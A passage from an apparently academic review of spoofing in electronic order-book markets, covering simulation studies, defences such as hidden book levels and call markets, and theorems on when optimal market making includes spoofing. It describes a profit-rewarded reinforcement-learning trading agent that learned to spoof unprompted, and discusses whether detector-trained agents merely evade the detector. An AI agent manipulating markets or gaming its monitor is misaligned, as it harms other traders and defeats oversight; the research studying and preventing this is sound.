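The market lost the most surplus where traders stopped learning from the order book. With 65 traders, large shocks and medium noise, surplus fell from about 97% of the maximum to 92%. The spoofer could no longer mislead anyone, but the market had lost the benefits of learning. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because the search may have missed an equilibrium in which some traders kept learning.

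### Why the learners keep listening

Each trader compares trading with and without learning from the order book, and in most of these markets the book is still informative enough to be worth using. If some traders stop learning from it, the false order moves prices less, which makes learning safer for the others. The share of learners therefore falls until the two approaches earn about the same, and in most environments some learners remain at that point.

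This explains why traders keep a fallible rule, but it doesn't show that they would be fooled if they could reason about spoofers. The simulated learners can change strategy between games, but within a game they cannot work out that the large order always vanishes when a seller gets close. Williams and Skrzypacz's market maker, by contrast, reasons correctly about spoofers and still reacts to cancelled orders. Spoofing and attention to orders can therefore coexist both when traders follow crude rules in a detailed order book and when they reason perfectly in a very simple market.

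The theory also predicts that spoofing is most common when neither too few nor too many traders know the asset's true value. If few know it, orders carry little information and a false one hardly moves the price. If many know it, a trader who cancels a sell order and then buys looks suspicious, because informed traders who aren't spoofing always trade in the same direction. Spoofing also increases with the number of honest cancellations, and cancelling is routine in practice. Wang and Wellman cite an estimate that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, half of them within a second.

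In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, spoofing raises trading costs even for honest traders who never fall for it. False orders make all orders less informative, which increases the market maker's risk of trading with someone who knows more. The market maker protects itself by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, and everyone who trades pays that gap. A spoofer can also send the false signal in one market and profit in another, by canceling an order for one asset and trading a second whose value tends to move with it.

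### Do real traders react?

Using complete order and trade data from the Korea Exchange that identified individual accounts, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) found in *Microstructure-based manipulation* that investors placed orders that had little chance of execution but created the impression of a large imbalance, given what the exchange disclosed at the time. Williams and Skrzypacz summarise a further result, that this spoofing was more profitable when the exchange did not disclose prices. This makes sense because an order to buy far below the market costs almost nothing, and observers who cannot see its price may mistake it for a serious bid. The spoofers tended to choose volatile shares in small companies whose managers disclosed little, so investors had few other sources of information.

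Automated traders use the same kind of evidence. In a 2023 study of high-frequency trading firms, the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) found that several firms used machine learning on a large scale to predict prices, and that their models relied mainly on order-book activity and the book's current state. The inputs include order-book imbalance, volume and price trends, measured over periods as short as the last millisecond. One typical model the AFM described has thousands of such inputs. The most recent data predict prices best. The regulator warned that its sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general.

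These firms' algorithms respond to imbalance, but this alone doesn't make them easy to fool. A model trained on data that include spoofing will weight imbalance by how informative it has been on average, much as Williams and Skrzypacz's market maker does. With thousands of inputs, it may also learn which large orders tend to be cancelled. The survey therefore shows that these algorithms respond to the signal spoofers falsify, while the Korean records are better evidence that falsifying it works.

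### Making the false order less persuasive

A defence can reduce what a spoofer gains from being believed or raise the cost of the false order. Wang and Wellman tested two ways to reduce the gain. In one, the exchange hides the best few prices on each side of the book. The spoofer must then place its order further from the current price, where it influences the learners' estimates less.

The simulation had 64 ordinary traders and one more who could choose whether to spoof. With small shocks and noisy readings, that trader always spoofed when the whole book was visible and never did when the exchange hid one price level. Hiding the level also deprives honest learners of information. The ordinary traders' surplus was about 42,200 with a full book and no spoofing, 41,800 with a full book and spoofing, and 41,950 with one level hidden, so hiding the level recovered only about a third of what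 they had lost to spoofing.

With large shocks, hiding levels of the order book did more harm than good. Surplus was about 41,600 or 41,200 with one level hidden, depending on the equilibrium, compared with 41,700 when the book was open and the spoofer active. With four levels hidden, no traders learned from the book and surplus fell below 39,700.

A spoofer might try to find the hidden prices by entering small test bids. Wang and Wellman simulated this and found that the spoofer had to make several attempts per time step for it to be worthwhile, and that sellers sometimes accepted the test bids. Orders that the spoofer kept among the hidden prices often traded at a loss.

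The other approach changes how traders learn and leaves the exchange as it is. The spoofer's order sits just behind the best bid, so a cautious learner can ignore the second price level on each side. In markets without a spoofer, the learner loses little by doing this, because most of the useful information is in the best prices. With small shocks, noisy readings and a spoofer present, the surplus was about 42,100 when everyone used the cautious rule, which matches the surplus of ordinary learners without a spoofer. It was about 41,700 when everyone used the ordinary rule with the same memory. The spoofer could move its order further back, where it has less effect, or up to the best bid, where sellers could fill it.

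Even so, in some of the equilibria found with the spoofer present, every trader uses the ordinary, vulnerable rule, although all of them would do better if they switched together. A trader who switched alone would presumably gain little, because everyone else's inflated bids would still set the price. Observers may therefore keep trusting a signal because other observers do.

Another adjustment makes learners bid slightly more, or ask slightly less, than their formula recommends. This helped trades go through, which raised surplus with or without a spoofer, but it did not reliably protect learners from false orders. In the original paper, Wang and Wellman also suggested giving recent orders more weight, so that the spoofer's frequent cancellations would work to its disadvantage, but they had only preliminary results.

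### Making the false order expensive

In a frequent call market, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and executes them together, rather than matching each one as it arrives, to reduce the spoofer's speed advantage. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, compared this design with an ordinary continuous market, using intervals of ten time steps and a spoofer with 200-unit orders similar to Wang and Wellman's.

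In a continuous market of 200 traders, where the common value returned slowly to its mean, the spoofer earned 6,664 and the others earned 6,049 on average. In the equivalent call market, the spoofer lost 20,796 and the others earned 6,739. The spoofer lost money there because sellers filled 1,457 units of its false orders, compared with only about 3 in the continuous market. It got no new prices during an interval in the call market, so it could not tell when to move its orders. Slowing the spoofer down in a continuous market also turned its profit into a loss. When traders could choose whether to spoof, they did so with a probability of 29% in the continuous market and never in the call market.

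Liu and colleagues ran only 100 simulations per case, compared with Wang and Wellman's 20,000, so small differences in Liu and colleagues' results mean little. The spoofer's loss is too large to dismiss, and it grew to 22,267 when they made the length of each interval random with the same average. But their spoofer keeps entering huge orders however much it loses, and smaller or less frequent false orders might do better.

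Spoofing also did harm in the call market. Honest traders earned more because they took the spoofer's money, but the market as a whole achieved 60% of the possible gains from trade, down from 77% without spoofing. In the continuous market, the share fell from 68% to 50%. Without a spoofer, the call market did better on this measure, and its prices also tracked the common value more closely. However, honest traders in a call market can't trade immediately, and the model's measure of surplus doesn't subtract anything for the delay.

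A fee for cancelling orders would also make false orders more expensive, without changing how the market works. But honest market makers would pay it too, because they cancel constantly as prices change. Wang and Wellman cite critics who argue that such fees would discourage market makers from trading and could slow a market's recovery from a crash.

### More liquidity

A market is liquid if people can trade large quantities quickly without moving the price much. Gu and colleagues varied liquidity by adding a market maker to a simulation with 12 learners and 12 zero-intelligence traders. In the most liquid version, the market maker's orders began 8 ticks on either side of the expected final value and were 10 ticks apart. In the least liquid version, they began 128 ticks away and were 100 ticks apart.

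The spoofer placed a large false buy order and a genuine order to sell one unit. The researchers tested three ways of setting the selling price: a fixed rule, a search for the best distance above the expected value, and reinforcement learning. They built the false order into all three, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would discover spoofing. The two optimised spoofers earned much more than the fixed one, especially in illiquid markets. The best selling price was 140 ticks above the expected value in the least liquid market and 10 ticks above it in the most liquid one. The spoofer also earned less and did less harm to learners in the most liquid market.

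The belief formula explains part of this. The market maker's low offers to sell increase A, so modest bids again look likely to succeed despite the false order. The market maker's offers also compete with the spoofer's own sale, because buyers take the cheapest offer first.

Liquidity lowers the cost of spoofing as well as the gain. The market maker keeps replacing its bids near the best price, and sellers trade with those bids before they reach the false order behind them. When Gu and colleagues slowed the spoofer from one arrival every 50 steps to one every 167, sellers filled more of its false orders, particularly in illiquid markets. In their simulations, the lower gain outweighs the extra protection. Honest traders don't pay for this defence directly and benefit from the narrower gap between buying and selling prices. The market maker bears the risk of keeping so many orders close to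 the current price, but Gu and colleagues measured only the effects on the other traders, not the market maker's profits.

Gu and colleagues, like Williams and Skrzypacz, find that spoofing pays poorly in very liquid markets, but the two models give different results for very illiquid ones. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, spoofing becomes rare there because cancelling an order and then trading in the opposite direction arouses suspicion. The learners in Gu and colleagues' model cannot become suspicious in this way, so the spoofer does best in very illiquid markets.

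## A profit-seeking trading agent that learned to spoof

Gu and colleagues let a program learn where to set its selling price, but they supplied the false buy order themselves. An earlier paper, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), modelled a trader who could choose between honest trading and spoofing.

The trader holds two kinds of futures contract, alpha and beta, in a rising market. The possible holdings form a grid two squares high and three wide, where a step up means buying an alpha and a step right means buying a beta. The trader starts in the top left corner, and the target is the top right. An obstacle in the top middle square represents a shortage of people willing to sell betas. An honest trader needs four steps to go around it, selling an alpha, buying two betas and buying the alpha back. A spoofing order moves the obstacle to the bottom row,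 so a spoofer can reach the target in two steps.

When honest and spoofing steps cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. When the researchers added a fine that raised the cost of a spoofing step from 1 to 4.53, only honest steps were optimal. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well, since spoofing remained optimal in some squares even when a false order moved the obstacle only one time in ten.

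The program found these answers by value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each square's value from the values of the squares it leads to. The researchers told it in advance what every action would do, so it never had to discover that false orders attract real ones. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) make the same criticism in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on a different grid. Their model therefore addresses when spoofing pays but leaves open whether a learner would find it.

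In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a profit-seeking trading agent would learn to spoof. Byrd gave a Q-learning agent ordinary trading commands, none labelled as spoofing, and rewarded it for profit.

### Ten traders who trust the book

Byrd simulated full trading days in a market with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred were zero-intelligence traders, much like Wang and Wellman's. Another 500 were value traders, who trade when the market price differs from their own estimate of the share's value. The last ten were order-book-imbalance traders, who don't estimate the share's value and instead try to predict its price from the waiting orders.

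Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies*, describe the rule that these ten traders follow. They calculate

I = volume waiting to buy / total volume waiting,

counting only orders near the best prices. A balanced book gives 0.5. In the 2020 experiments, the traders bet on a rise when I went above 0.67 and on a fall when it went below 0.33. They closed the bet once I had slipped back by 0.085 from its most favourable level. Ana's false order in the small order book would have raised I from 0.5 to 0.8, more than enough to make them buy. Nothing in the rule depends on how long an order has been waiting or how often similar orders have vanished.

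Most of these traders lost money even without a spoofer. In the 2020 experiments, the trader closest to the exchange earned an average of $2,681 a day because its orders arrived first. The second closest lost $3,297 and the furthest lost $24,474. The losing traders kept trading because they could not change their strategy.

In the 2022 market, messages from the imbalance traders took between 21 and 399 microseconds to reach the exchange. Byrd put the experimental agent right beside the exchange, with a delay of 33 nanoseconds, so it could cancel an order long before any of those traders could respond to a change in the order book.

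Byrd first confirmed that spoofing worked in this market by running a hand-coded spoofer. When its false orders were small, the imbalance traders reacted less and the spoofer earned less. The distance between the false order and the best price made no difference within the range tested.

### Seven questions and six commands

The learning agent then took the hand-coded spoofer's place. Its information about the market came from up to seven yes-or-no questions:

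- Does it own shares?
- Did it buy them on good terms?
- Could it buy now at a reasonable price?
- Would selling now meet its profit target?
- Would selling now lose more than its permitted maximum?
- Does it have unfilled orders?
- Has the market moved since it placed them?

These answers distinguish at most 128 situations. In each, the agent could buy immediately, place a passive order to buy slightly below the current price, sell its shares, cancel its unfilled orders, replace them at an updated price, or do nothing. Its table therefore needed at most 768 numbers. Byrd fixed the number of shares the agent could own and the size of its passive orders.

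The agent's reward was its gain or loss in dollars whenever it sold its shares, minus a small fee for every message it sent to the exchange. The reward didn't include a bonus for moving the price or a penalty for misleading anyone.

An agent that owns no shares can use a passive buy order to get some at a lower price. Once it owns its full allowance, the same order has no obvious honest purpose, but it makes the order book look buy-heavy and may raise the price at which the agent can sell. The learning agent had to find a profitable sequence of the six commands itself, but Byrd also used them to write a fixed spoofing policy. That policy buys immediately, places a passive order while waiting for a better price, updates that order as the market moves, sells, and cancels the passive order.

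It chose actions at random, but with a preference for those that its table rated highly:

P(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(j),

where Q(a) is the table's current estimate for action a and the sum runs over all the available actions j. Each agent trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more, on which Byrd measured its results. Byrd repeated this ten times for each version of the agent.

### Recognising a spoofer from twenty actions

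No single command amounts to spoofing, so Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it from sequences of twenty orders and cancellations by the same trader. The training data came from the earlier simulations with the hand-coded spoofer and contained about 2.6 million sequences, 84,666 of them (3.2%) from the spoofer. The network gives each sequence a score, Θ, from 0 for innocent to 1 for spoofing.

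Byrd set aside a fifth of the sequences for testing. On these, the final detector missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 others. This is an impressive result, though spoofing would probably be much rarer in a real market.

The detector used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. Byrd left out price and size because adding them did not improve accuracy. The detector therefore cannot distinguish an order for one share from an order for 2,500, although only the large one would have much effect on the imbalance traders.

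The network's task was also easier than recognizing spoofing in general, because Byrd labelled a sequence as spoofing if the hand-coded spoofer had produced it. The network only had to tell that program from a few other simple ones. The market had no market makers, whose constant orders and cancellations look much more like a spoofer's than those programs' do.

### With and without waiting orders

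Byrd first restricted the learning agent to buying immediately, selling and doing nothing. It earned an average of $405 a day and lost money on only 5% of days, and its detector score was almost zero. With all six commands, the agent's average detector score was 0.755, close to the handwritten spoofing policy's 0.842. Its profit depended on the size of its passive orders. The table shows average daily results in dollars.

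| Order size (shares) | Learning agent | Fastest imbalance trader | Each other imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 23,644 | 63,851 | −118,565 |
| 1,000 | 100,450 | 20,455 | −293,520 |
| 1,250 | 119,480 | −73,265 | −499,619 |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | −101,012 | −546,697 |
| 2,000 | 96,195 | −143,260 | −614,292 |
| 2,500 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 |

The agent learned to spoof without being instructed to. Even at 2,500 shares, well past the most profitable size, it earned about 150 times as much as the restricted agent. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a later paper that Byrd co-wrote, attributes the spoofing to the agent's ability to place and cancel limit orders. The experiment cannot separate the effects of placing and canceling, because the restricted agent could do neither. Testing an agent that could place passive orders but not cancel them would have shown how much cancellation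 mattered.

*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student project supervised by Byrd, replaced the table with a neural network. The new agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel orders, but it often learned to make money without spoofing.

Larger false orders did more damage to the imbalance traders, but the agent's profit peaked when the orders were 1,500 shares. Byrd reports that the unconstrained agent suffered rare but catastrophic losses, and suspects that they happened when somebody filled its false orders. Such a loss grows with the size of the order, which may be why the largest orders earned less. The signal therefore had a cost, but the agent's speed kept it low enough for spoofing to be profitable.

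Multiplying these averages by the number of traders of each type shows where the money went. At 2,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $7 million a day, and the learning agent kept less than 1% of it. Nearly all the rest went to the zero-intelligence and value traders. Byrd suggests that they gained because the imbalance traders could no longer exploit them. But the zero-intelligence traders had made a small profit even when nobody spoofed, so they were unlikely to have been exploited before. More likely, they sold to imbalance traders who were paying too much, as some of Wang and Wellman's zero-intelligence traders did. With 750-share orders, even the fastest imbalance trader earned more from the distorted market than the spoofing agent did.

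### Two corrections

Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing during training. The first method, reward shaping, reduces the reward for a profitable sale according to how suspicious the agent's last twenty actions look:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ).

A sale that earns 1,000 dollars after a sequence scoring 0.9 counts as only 100 dollars. That is still more than an honest sale that earns 50, so the score would have to exceed 0.95 for the honest sale to be rewarded more. Shaping works only if the detector scores spoofing close to 1 or if spoofing isn't much more profitable than honest trading. Losses count in full, so the agent still learns to avoid having its false orders filled.

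Byrd's multiplier is meant to change the agent's best policy. Reward shaping was originally a way to help agents learn faster without changing what they eventually learn. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a bonus for moving between situations leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus equals the difference between fixed values assigned to those situations. Any other kind of change to the reward risks altering the best policy.

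The second method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each choice, the program adds every possible action in turn to the agent's recent history and asks the detector for a score. It then uses

P(a) = e^(Q(a) × (1 − Θ(a))) / Σ e^(Q(j) × (1 − Θ(j))),

where Θ(a) is the score that the history would have if the agent took action a.

Suppose the agent can either place a false order, with an estimate of 4, or do nothing, with an estimate of 1. Without the detector, it places the order 95% of the time. If the order would raise the detector's score to 0.95 and doing nothing would leave it at zero, the probability drops to 31%. With a score of 1, the probability would still be 27%, because the formula only pulls an action's estimate towards zero and doesn't rule the action out. If the estimate is negative, pulling it towards zero makes the action more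 likely.

Byrd took reranking from research on text-based games. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used a classifier trained on a children's comic about good and bad behaviour to rerank a player's options at every step. They found that this balanced the game's goals against acceptable behaviour better than adding the two rewards together.

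Shaping lowers the estimates for spoofing in the agent's table. With reranking, those estimates still reflect the full profit from spoofing, as far as the agent has experienced it, so removing the detector after training could bring the spoofing back.

Byrd compared the corrected agents with the earlier ones, using the unconstrained agent's profit at 2,500 shares and its average score across all order sizes.

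| Agent | Detector score | Daily profit | Daily result of each slower imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Handwritten spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Unconstrained | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| With reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| With action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Both corrections also eliminated the rare catastrophic losses.

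### Do the corrected agents still spoof?

Byrd concludes that the corrected agents make good profits without learning to spoof. The detector scores support this, but the agents' profits and the other traders' losses are harder to explain. The corrected agents earned about fifty times as much as the restricted one. The slower imbalance traders each lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day when the corrected agents were trading, compared with about $1,800 when the restricted agent was. The larger losses are more than half of what these traders lost to the handwritten policy, which was designed to spoof.

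Some of this could be innocent. The corrected agents may have bought shares at lower prices because they could place passive orders and the restricted agent could not. Byrd's handwritten honest policy, which earned $517 a day, never placed passive orders either, so the experiments don't show what an honest agent could earn with them. Even an agent that wanted the shares would mislead the imbalance traders by placing a large passive order, because their rule responds only to volume.

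But a low average score doesn't rule out spoofing. If the detector scores most sequences close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.043 could mean that about one sequence in 23 is still plain spoofing. The agents may also have found sequences that mislead the imbalance traders without resembling the hand-coded spoofer. Under reward shaping, profit from such a sequence counts in full toward the agent's reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training language models with a lie detector can make them either honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the conditions.

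The study uses the same detector to train the agent and to judge the result, which is its underlying weakness. Byrd acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score, and that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". *The Agentic Regulator* describes the outcome more cautiously, as a significant reduction in "the appearance of such behaviors".

Two checks would not depend on the detector. One is to count how often the agent places a buy order when it already owns its full allowance of shares, then cancels that order after selling. The other is to retrain the agent in a market without imbalance traders. If it still places large passive orders there, it probably has an honest use for them. If it stops, the orders were profitable only because imbalance traders reacted to them.

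Byrd recommends that firms train their agents with several detectors and that regulators consider requiring this, partly because the US derivatives regulator (CFTC, 2013) does not count reckless trading as spoofing. Several detectors would be harder to evade than one, but checking whether they had worked would still require evidence other than their scores.

### What the agent had to discover

Byrd's agent discovered more than the trader in Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' grid. Nobody told it that a passive order would raise the price, or that it should place one while trying to sell. It had to learn from its profits that the order was useful when selling, and then when to sell and cancel the order.

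The setup made spoofing much easier to learn, though. The passive order was already large enough to unbalance the order book, and a single command made the update that a spoofer must repeat to keep an order close to the best price without being filled. The agent could tell from one of the seven questions when an update was due. With only six commands to try, it was likely to find the right sequence early by chance. A program that also had to choose the price and size of every order would have far more possibilities to explore.

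In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) found that a program learned to manipulate a simulated market when prices responded to its trades, but not when prices were fixed in advance, as they are when developers test a strategy on historical data.

The reaction in Byrd's market came from ten traders programmed to trust the order book even when doing so lost them money, whereas Wang and Wellman's traders could stop learning from it. The size of the agent's profit is therefore weak evidence of how much spoofing would earn against traders who can stop trusting the order book.

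## A test on Nasdaq data of when spoofing is the best strategy

Byrd's agent learned to spoof in an artificial market with ten especially gullible traders. Cartea and colleagues replaced those traders with the average behaviour of real ones. Using Nasdaq data from April 2023 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, they estimated how often limit orders fill when buy orders outweigh sell orders in the order book, and when the reverse is true. They derived mathematically when a market maker's best strategy includes spoofing. Any program that learns the best strategy will spoof in those circumstances, whatever learning method it uses.

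### Seven actions and a penalty

The market maker acts every five seconds, every second or every half second. It knows its inventory q, the number of shares it holds (negative if it has sold shares it must later buy back), and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. The book is buy-heavy if the imbalance at the best prices is above 1/3, which means more than twice as many shares are waiting at the best bid as at the best offer. It is sell-heavy if the imbalance is below −1/3, and neutral otherwise.

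The market maker then chooses one of seven actions:

- place a limit order to buy one share at the best bid
- place a limit order to sell one share at the best offer
- place a large limit order to buy at the best bid
- place a large limit order to sell at the best offer
- buy one share with a market order
- sell one share with a market order
- do nothing

Any unfilled part of a limit order disappears before the next decision. Spoofing here means placing a large order on one side of the book and then, at the next decision, an order of any size on the other side. So no single action is spoofing, whereas the trader in Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) chooses directly how much to spoof.

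The reward at each step is

change in wealth − α × (new inventory)².

Wealth includes shares, valued at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. A limit order that fills therefore earns half the spread (the gap between those two prices), and a market order loses half of it. The midpoint is equally likely to move up or down by one tick at each step, so holding shares brings no expected profit. The constant α measures the market maker's aversion to inventory. Three shares carry nine times the penalty of one, so a market maker that holds shares wants to sell them, and one that owes shares wants to buy.

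### Why a seller would place a large buy order

The model assumes that at most one share of a large order fills, with the same probability as a small order on that side, so both bring the same immediate reward. They differ only in their effect on the order book. A large buy order makes the book buy-heavy at the next decision and a large sell order makes it sell-heavy, while a small order does not affect how the book changes.

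Suppose the market maker holds q shares and the book is sell-heavy. The value of placing a large buy order is

p × [ϑ/2 − α(q + 1)² + δ v(buy-heavy, q + 1)] + (1 − p) × [−αq² + δ v(buy-heavy, q)].

Here p is the chance that a bid fills, ϑ is the spread, δ is the weight on future rewards, and v is the value of acting optimally from the next state onward. The value of a small buy order has the same form, except that v is an average over the states the order book might move to on its own.

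When α is tiny, the inventory terms almost vanish and the arithmetic becomes simple. Take Apple at five-second intervals:

1. In a sell-heavy book, a bid fills with probability 0.621 and an offer with probability 0.439. Either earns half the spread, so buying is better for now, even for a market maker that will eventually have to sell.
2. After a small buy order, the book is sell-heavy about 32% of the time, neutral 41% and buy-heavy 28% (the published figures are rounded). If the market maker then chooses whichever side is more likely to fill, its chance of trading is about 0.57.
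3. After a large buy order, the book is buy-heavy, and an offer fills with probability 0.582. The large order is therefore slightly better than the small one.
4. In the buy-heavy book, similar reasoning favours a large sell order, which makes the book sell-heavy again.

When α is very low, the best strategy is to alternate between large buy orders and large sell orders. For Apple, this fills an order at about 60% of decisions, compared with 57% for a market maker that places only small orders on the better side. For Cisco, it raises the rate from about 14% to 18%. A market maker trading one share at a time would earn only about a dollar more per trading day from either stock.

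### The theorem and the six shares

The main theorem assumes an ordering of the fill probabilities. Offers must fill least often in a sell-heavy book, more often in a neutral one and most often in a buy-heavy one, while bids follow the reverse order. Two conditions then have to hold:

- In a buy-heavy book, bids fill less often than offers.
- In a sell-heavy book, offers fill less often than bids.

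If they do, there are values of α at which the best strategy includes spoofing. At those values, a market maker that holds shares will place a misleading buy order in a sell-heavy book, and one that owes shares will place a misleading sell order in a buy-heavy book. In a neutral book, the theorem guarantees that a market maker in one of these two positions will spoof, but it doesn't establish which.

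Apple passes the test at five seconds. When the book is sell-heavy, neutral and buy-heavy, its offers fill with probability 0.439, 0.478 and 0.582 respectively, and its bids with probability 0.621, 0.521 and 0.469. Both sets of probabilities are in the required order, and the two conditions hold because 0.469 is less than 0.582 and 0.439 is less than 0.621. The other five stocks also pass.

| Share, five seconds | Buy-heavy: bids | Buy-heavy: offers | Sell-heavy: offers | Sell-heavy: bids |
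|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.469 | 0.582 | 0.439 | 0.621 |
| Amazon | 0.420 | 0.567 | 0.416 | 0.559 |
| Cisco | 0.071 | 0.177 | 0.067 | 0.185 |
| Intel | 0.112 | 0.235 | 0.097 | 0.212 |
| Microsoft | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.558 | 0.610 |
| Tesla | 0.605 | 0.673 | 0.605 | 0.668 |

All six shares also meet both conditions at one second and at half a second. The assumed ordering holds in every case except Tesla's bids at one second, which miss it by 0.0001.

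The conditions depend on an assumption that may not hold. For a market maker that holds shares, the best action changes as α rises, from a small buy order to a large buy order, then a large sell order, a small sell order and finally a market order to sell. The 2023 paper assumed that each of these actions is best over some range of α. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's three authors, recognises that a range can be empty. The market maker might then go straight from small buy orders to sell orders without spoofing.

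The thesis therefore adds two conditions. A large order must tilt the book more reliably than chance would, and the probability of selling in a buy-heavy book must be close enough to the probability of buying in a sell-heavy one. At the half-second interval, Microsoft fails the second condition. Its offers fill with probability 0.133 in a buy-heavy book, while its bids fill with probability 0.122 in a sell-heavy one. A market maker that finds the book buy-heavy may therefore prefer to place a small sell order and hope the book stays buy-heavy. The other 17 combinations of share and interval pass. Spoofing could still be the best strategy in the case that fails, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

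### When the spoofer wants a fill

In the usual account of spoofing, the spoofer takes the risk that the fake order will be filled. That risk falls quickly if the order is brief. In a neutral book, an Apple bid fills with probability 0.52 within five seconds, 0.15 within one second and 0.07 within half a second. For Cisco, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.015 and 0.006.

In this model, though, a fill can also be a benefit. A market maker that places a large buy order is glad to have it filled when

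ϑ/2 > α(2q + 1) + δ [v(buy-heavy, q) − v(buy-heavy, q + 1)].

The left side is the half-spread the market maker earns by buying. The right side is the extra inventory penalty now, plus the expected cost of carrying one more share until it can sell. When α is small, the market maker would rather buy the share, because the tilted book will help it sell the share and earn another half-spread.

The 2023 paper calls the sequence type I spoofing if the misleading order doesn't fill and type II if it does. The theorem shows that each can be part of a best strategy, though perhaps at different values of α. These labels depend on whether the order filled, not on whether the market maker wanted it to. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, therefore reserve the word "spoofing" for sequences in which the market maker doesn't want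 the misleading order to fill. They call the others manipulation for a round-trip trade, meaning a purchase followed by a sale.

The theorem guarantees only the round-trip kind, because its proof lets α shrink towards zero, where a fill is always welcome. The evidence for spoofing in the narrower sense comes from solving the model numerically for particular shares. At five-second intervals, Cartea and colleagues found only the round-trip kind in their Amazon example but both kinds in their Cisco example, where fills became unwelcome at higher values of α. At half-second intervals, García Arenas describes such a switch for both shares.

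The difference between Amazon and Cisco probably comes from another disadvantage of spoofing. The market maker can take only one action at a time, so it isn't trying to sell while it is placing a misleading buy order. Suppose it wants to sell one Amazon share in a sell-heavy book. Two honest attempts give it a 42% chance in the first five seconds and about 47% in the next five, or 69% overall. If it spends the first five seconds on a large buy order, its chance of selling in the next five is only 57%, and there is a 56% chance that it has bought another share in the meantime, so the buy order makes sense only if it wants to buy.

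With Cisco, two honest attempts to sell have a 15% chance of success. Placing a large buy order and then trying to sell once has an 18% chance, so tilting the order book toward buying more than makes up for the lost attempt. The tilt also tends to last longer than with Amazon. A buy-heavy book is still buy-heavy five seconds later 54% of the time for Cisco and 32% for Amazon. The market maker still has a 19% chance of buying another share by mistake, so spoofing is worthwhile only if that would do it little harm.

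García Arenas argues that a market maker willing to buy and then sell is not just doing its job when it places large orders, because it could do that job with small ones. In the model, a large order has the same immediate reward as a small one, so the only reason to prefer it is that it tilts the order book. The market maker intends the tilt by the behavioural definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, because it would have no reason to place the large order if the book were going to tilt anyway.

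Unlike Ana, the round-trip manipulator wants someone to sell to it, so its offer is sincere for the one share that can fill. The rest of the order is false, and it costs nothing because it can never fill in the model.

### Inventory aversion and the spread

A market maker that strongly dislikes inventory won't place misleading orders, because the chance of a fill costs it too much. Cartea and colleagues derive a level of α above which spoofing cannot be the best strategy. For a market maker holding q shares, it is

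ϑ × [(p_bid − p_offer)/2 + 1/m] / [p_offer (2q − 1) + p_bid (2q + 1)],

where p_bid and p_offer are the fill probabilities in the current book and m is the smallest probability with which the book moves between any two states on its own. A matching formula covers negative inventories. The limit falls as q grows, so a market maker that is already overstocked is less likely to spoof.

For Apple at five seconds, the highest value of this limit is nearly twice the spread. Cartea and colleagues remark that α must be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread for anyone to be willing to make markets. A firm that made its program cautious enough to rule out spoofing by this limit would therefore make it too cautious to trade. Spoofing may well stop at an α far below this limit, but the formula can't be used to find that value.

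The spread multiplies the whole expression, so halving it halves the limit. Without a spread, limit orders would earn nothing and market orders would cost nothing, so the market maker could trade immediately and would not need a misleading order. Gu and colleagues also found that spoofing was less profitable when a market maker kept its buy and sell prices close together. But the spread cannot fall below one tick. Cisco and Intel had average spreads of about 1.005 ticks, close to that minimum, and the theorem's two conditions still held for both.

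### Two market makers

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers whose large orders affect the same book. One is cautious, with α = 0.0001, and the other is bold, with α = 0.00001. When they have large orders on opposite sides, the book develops as if neither order existed. Each market maker sees which way the book leans but not the other's inventory.

The researchers first trained each program offline by solving the one-trader model, which ignores the rival. They then ran the two programs together for 50 decisions, 10,000 times. In the online version, the programs started from the offline solutions and kept learning together through Q-learning until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 steps. The researchers ran this learning process 1,000 times.

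The published figures for each market maker trading alone are inconsistent. For Cisco with half-second steps, the cautious market maker starting with four shares spoofs 9.55 times in one column and 7.73 times in another, although both columns describe the same situation. The other stocks show similar mismatches. The figures would be consistent if each row listed the cautious market maker's three results and then the bold one's three, instead of alternating between them as the headings indicate. The table below uses that order for the "alone" column. It gives the average number of spoofing sequences in 50 half-second steps, with the cautious market maker first.

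| Share and starting inventories | Alone | Together, trained offline | Together, trained online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, both 0 | 27.0 / 32.4 | 30.7 / 32.8 | 21.3 / 32.1 |
| Amazon, both 4 | 14.5 / 17.4 | 16.2 / 18.3 | 1.2 / 15.2 |
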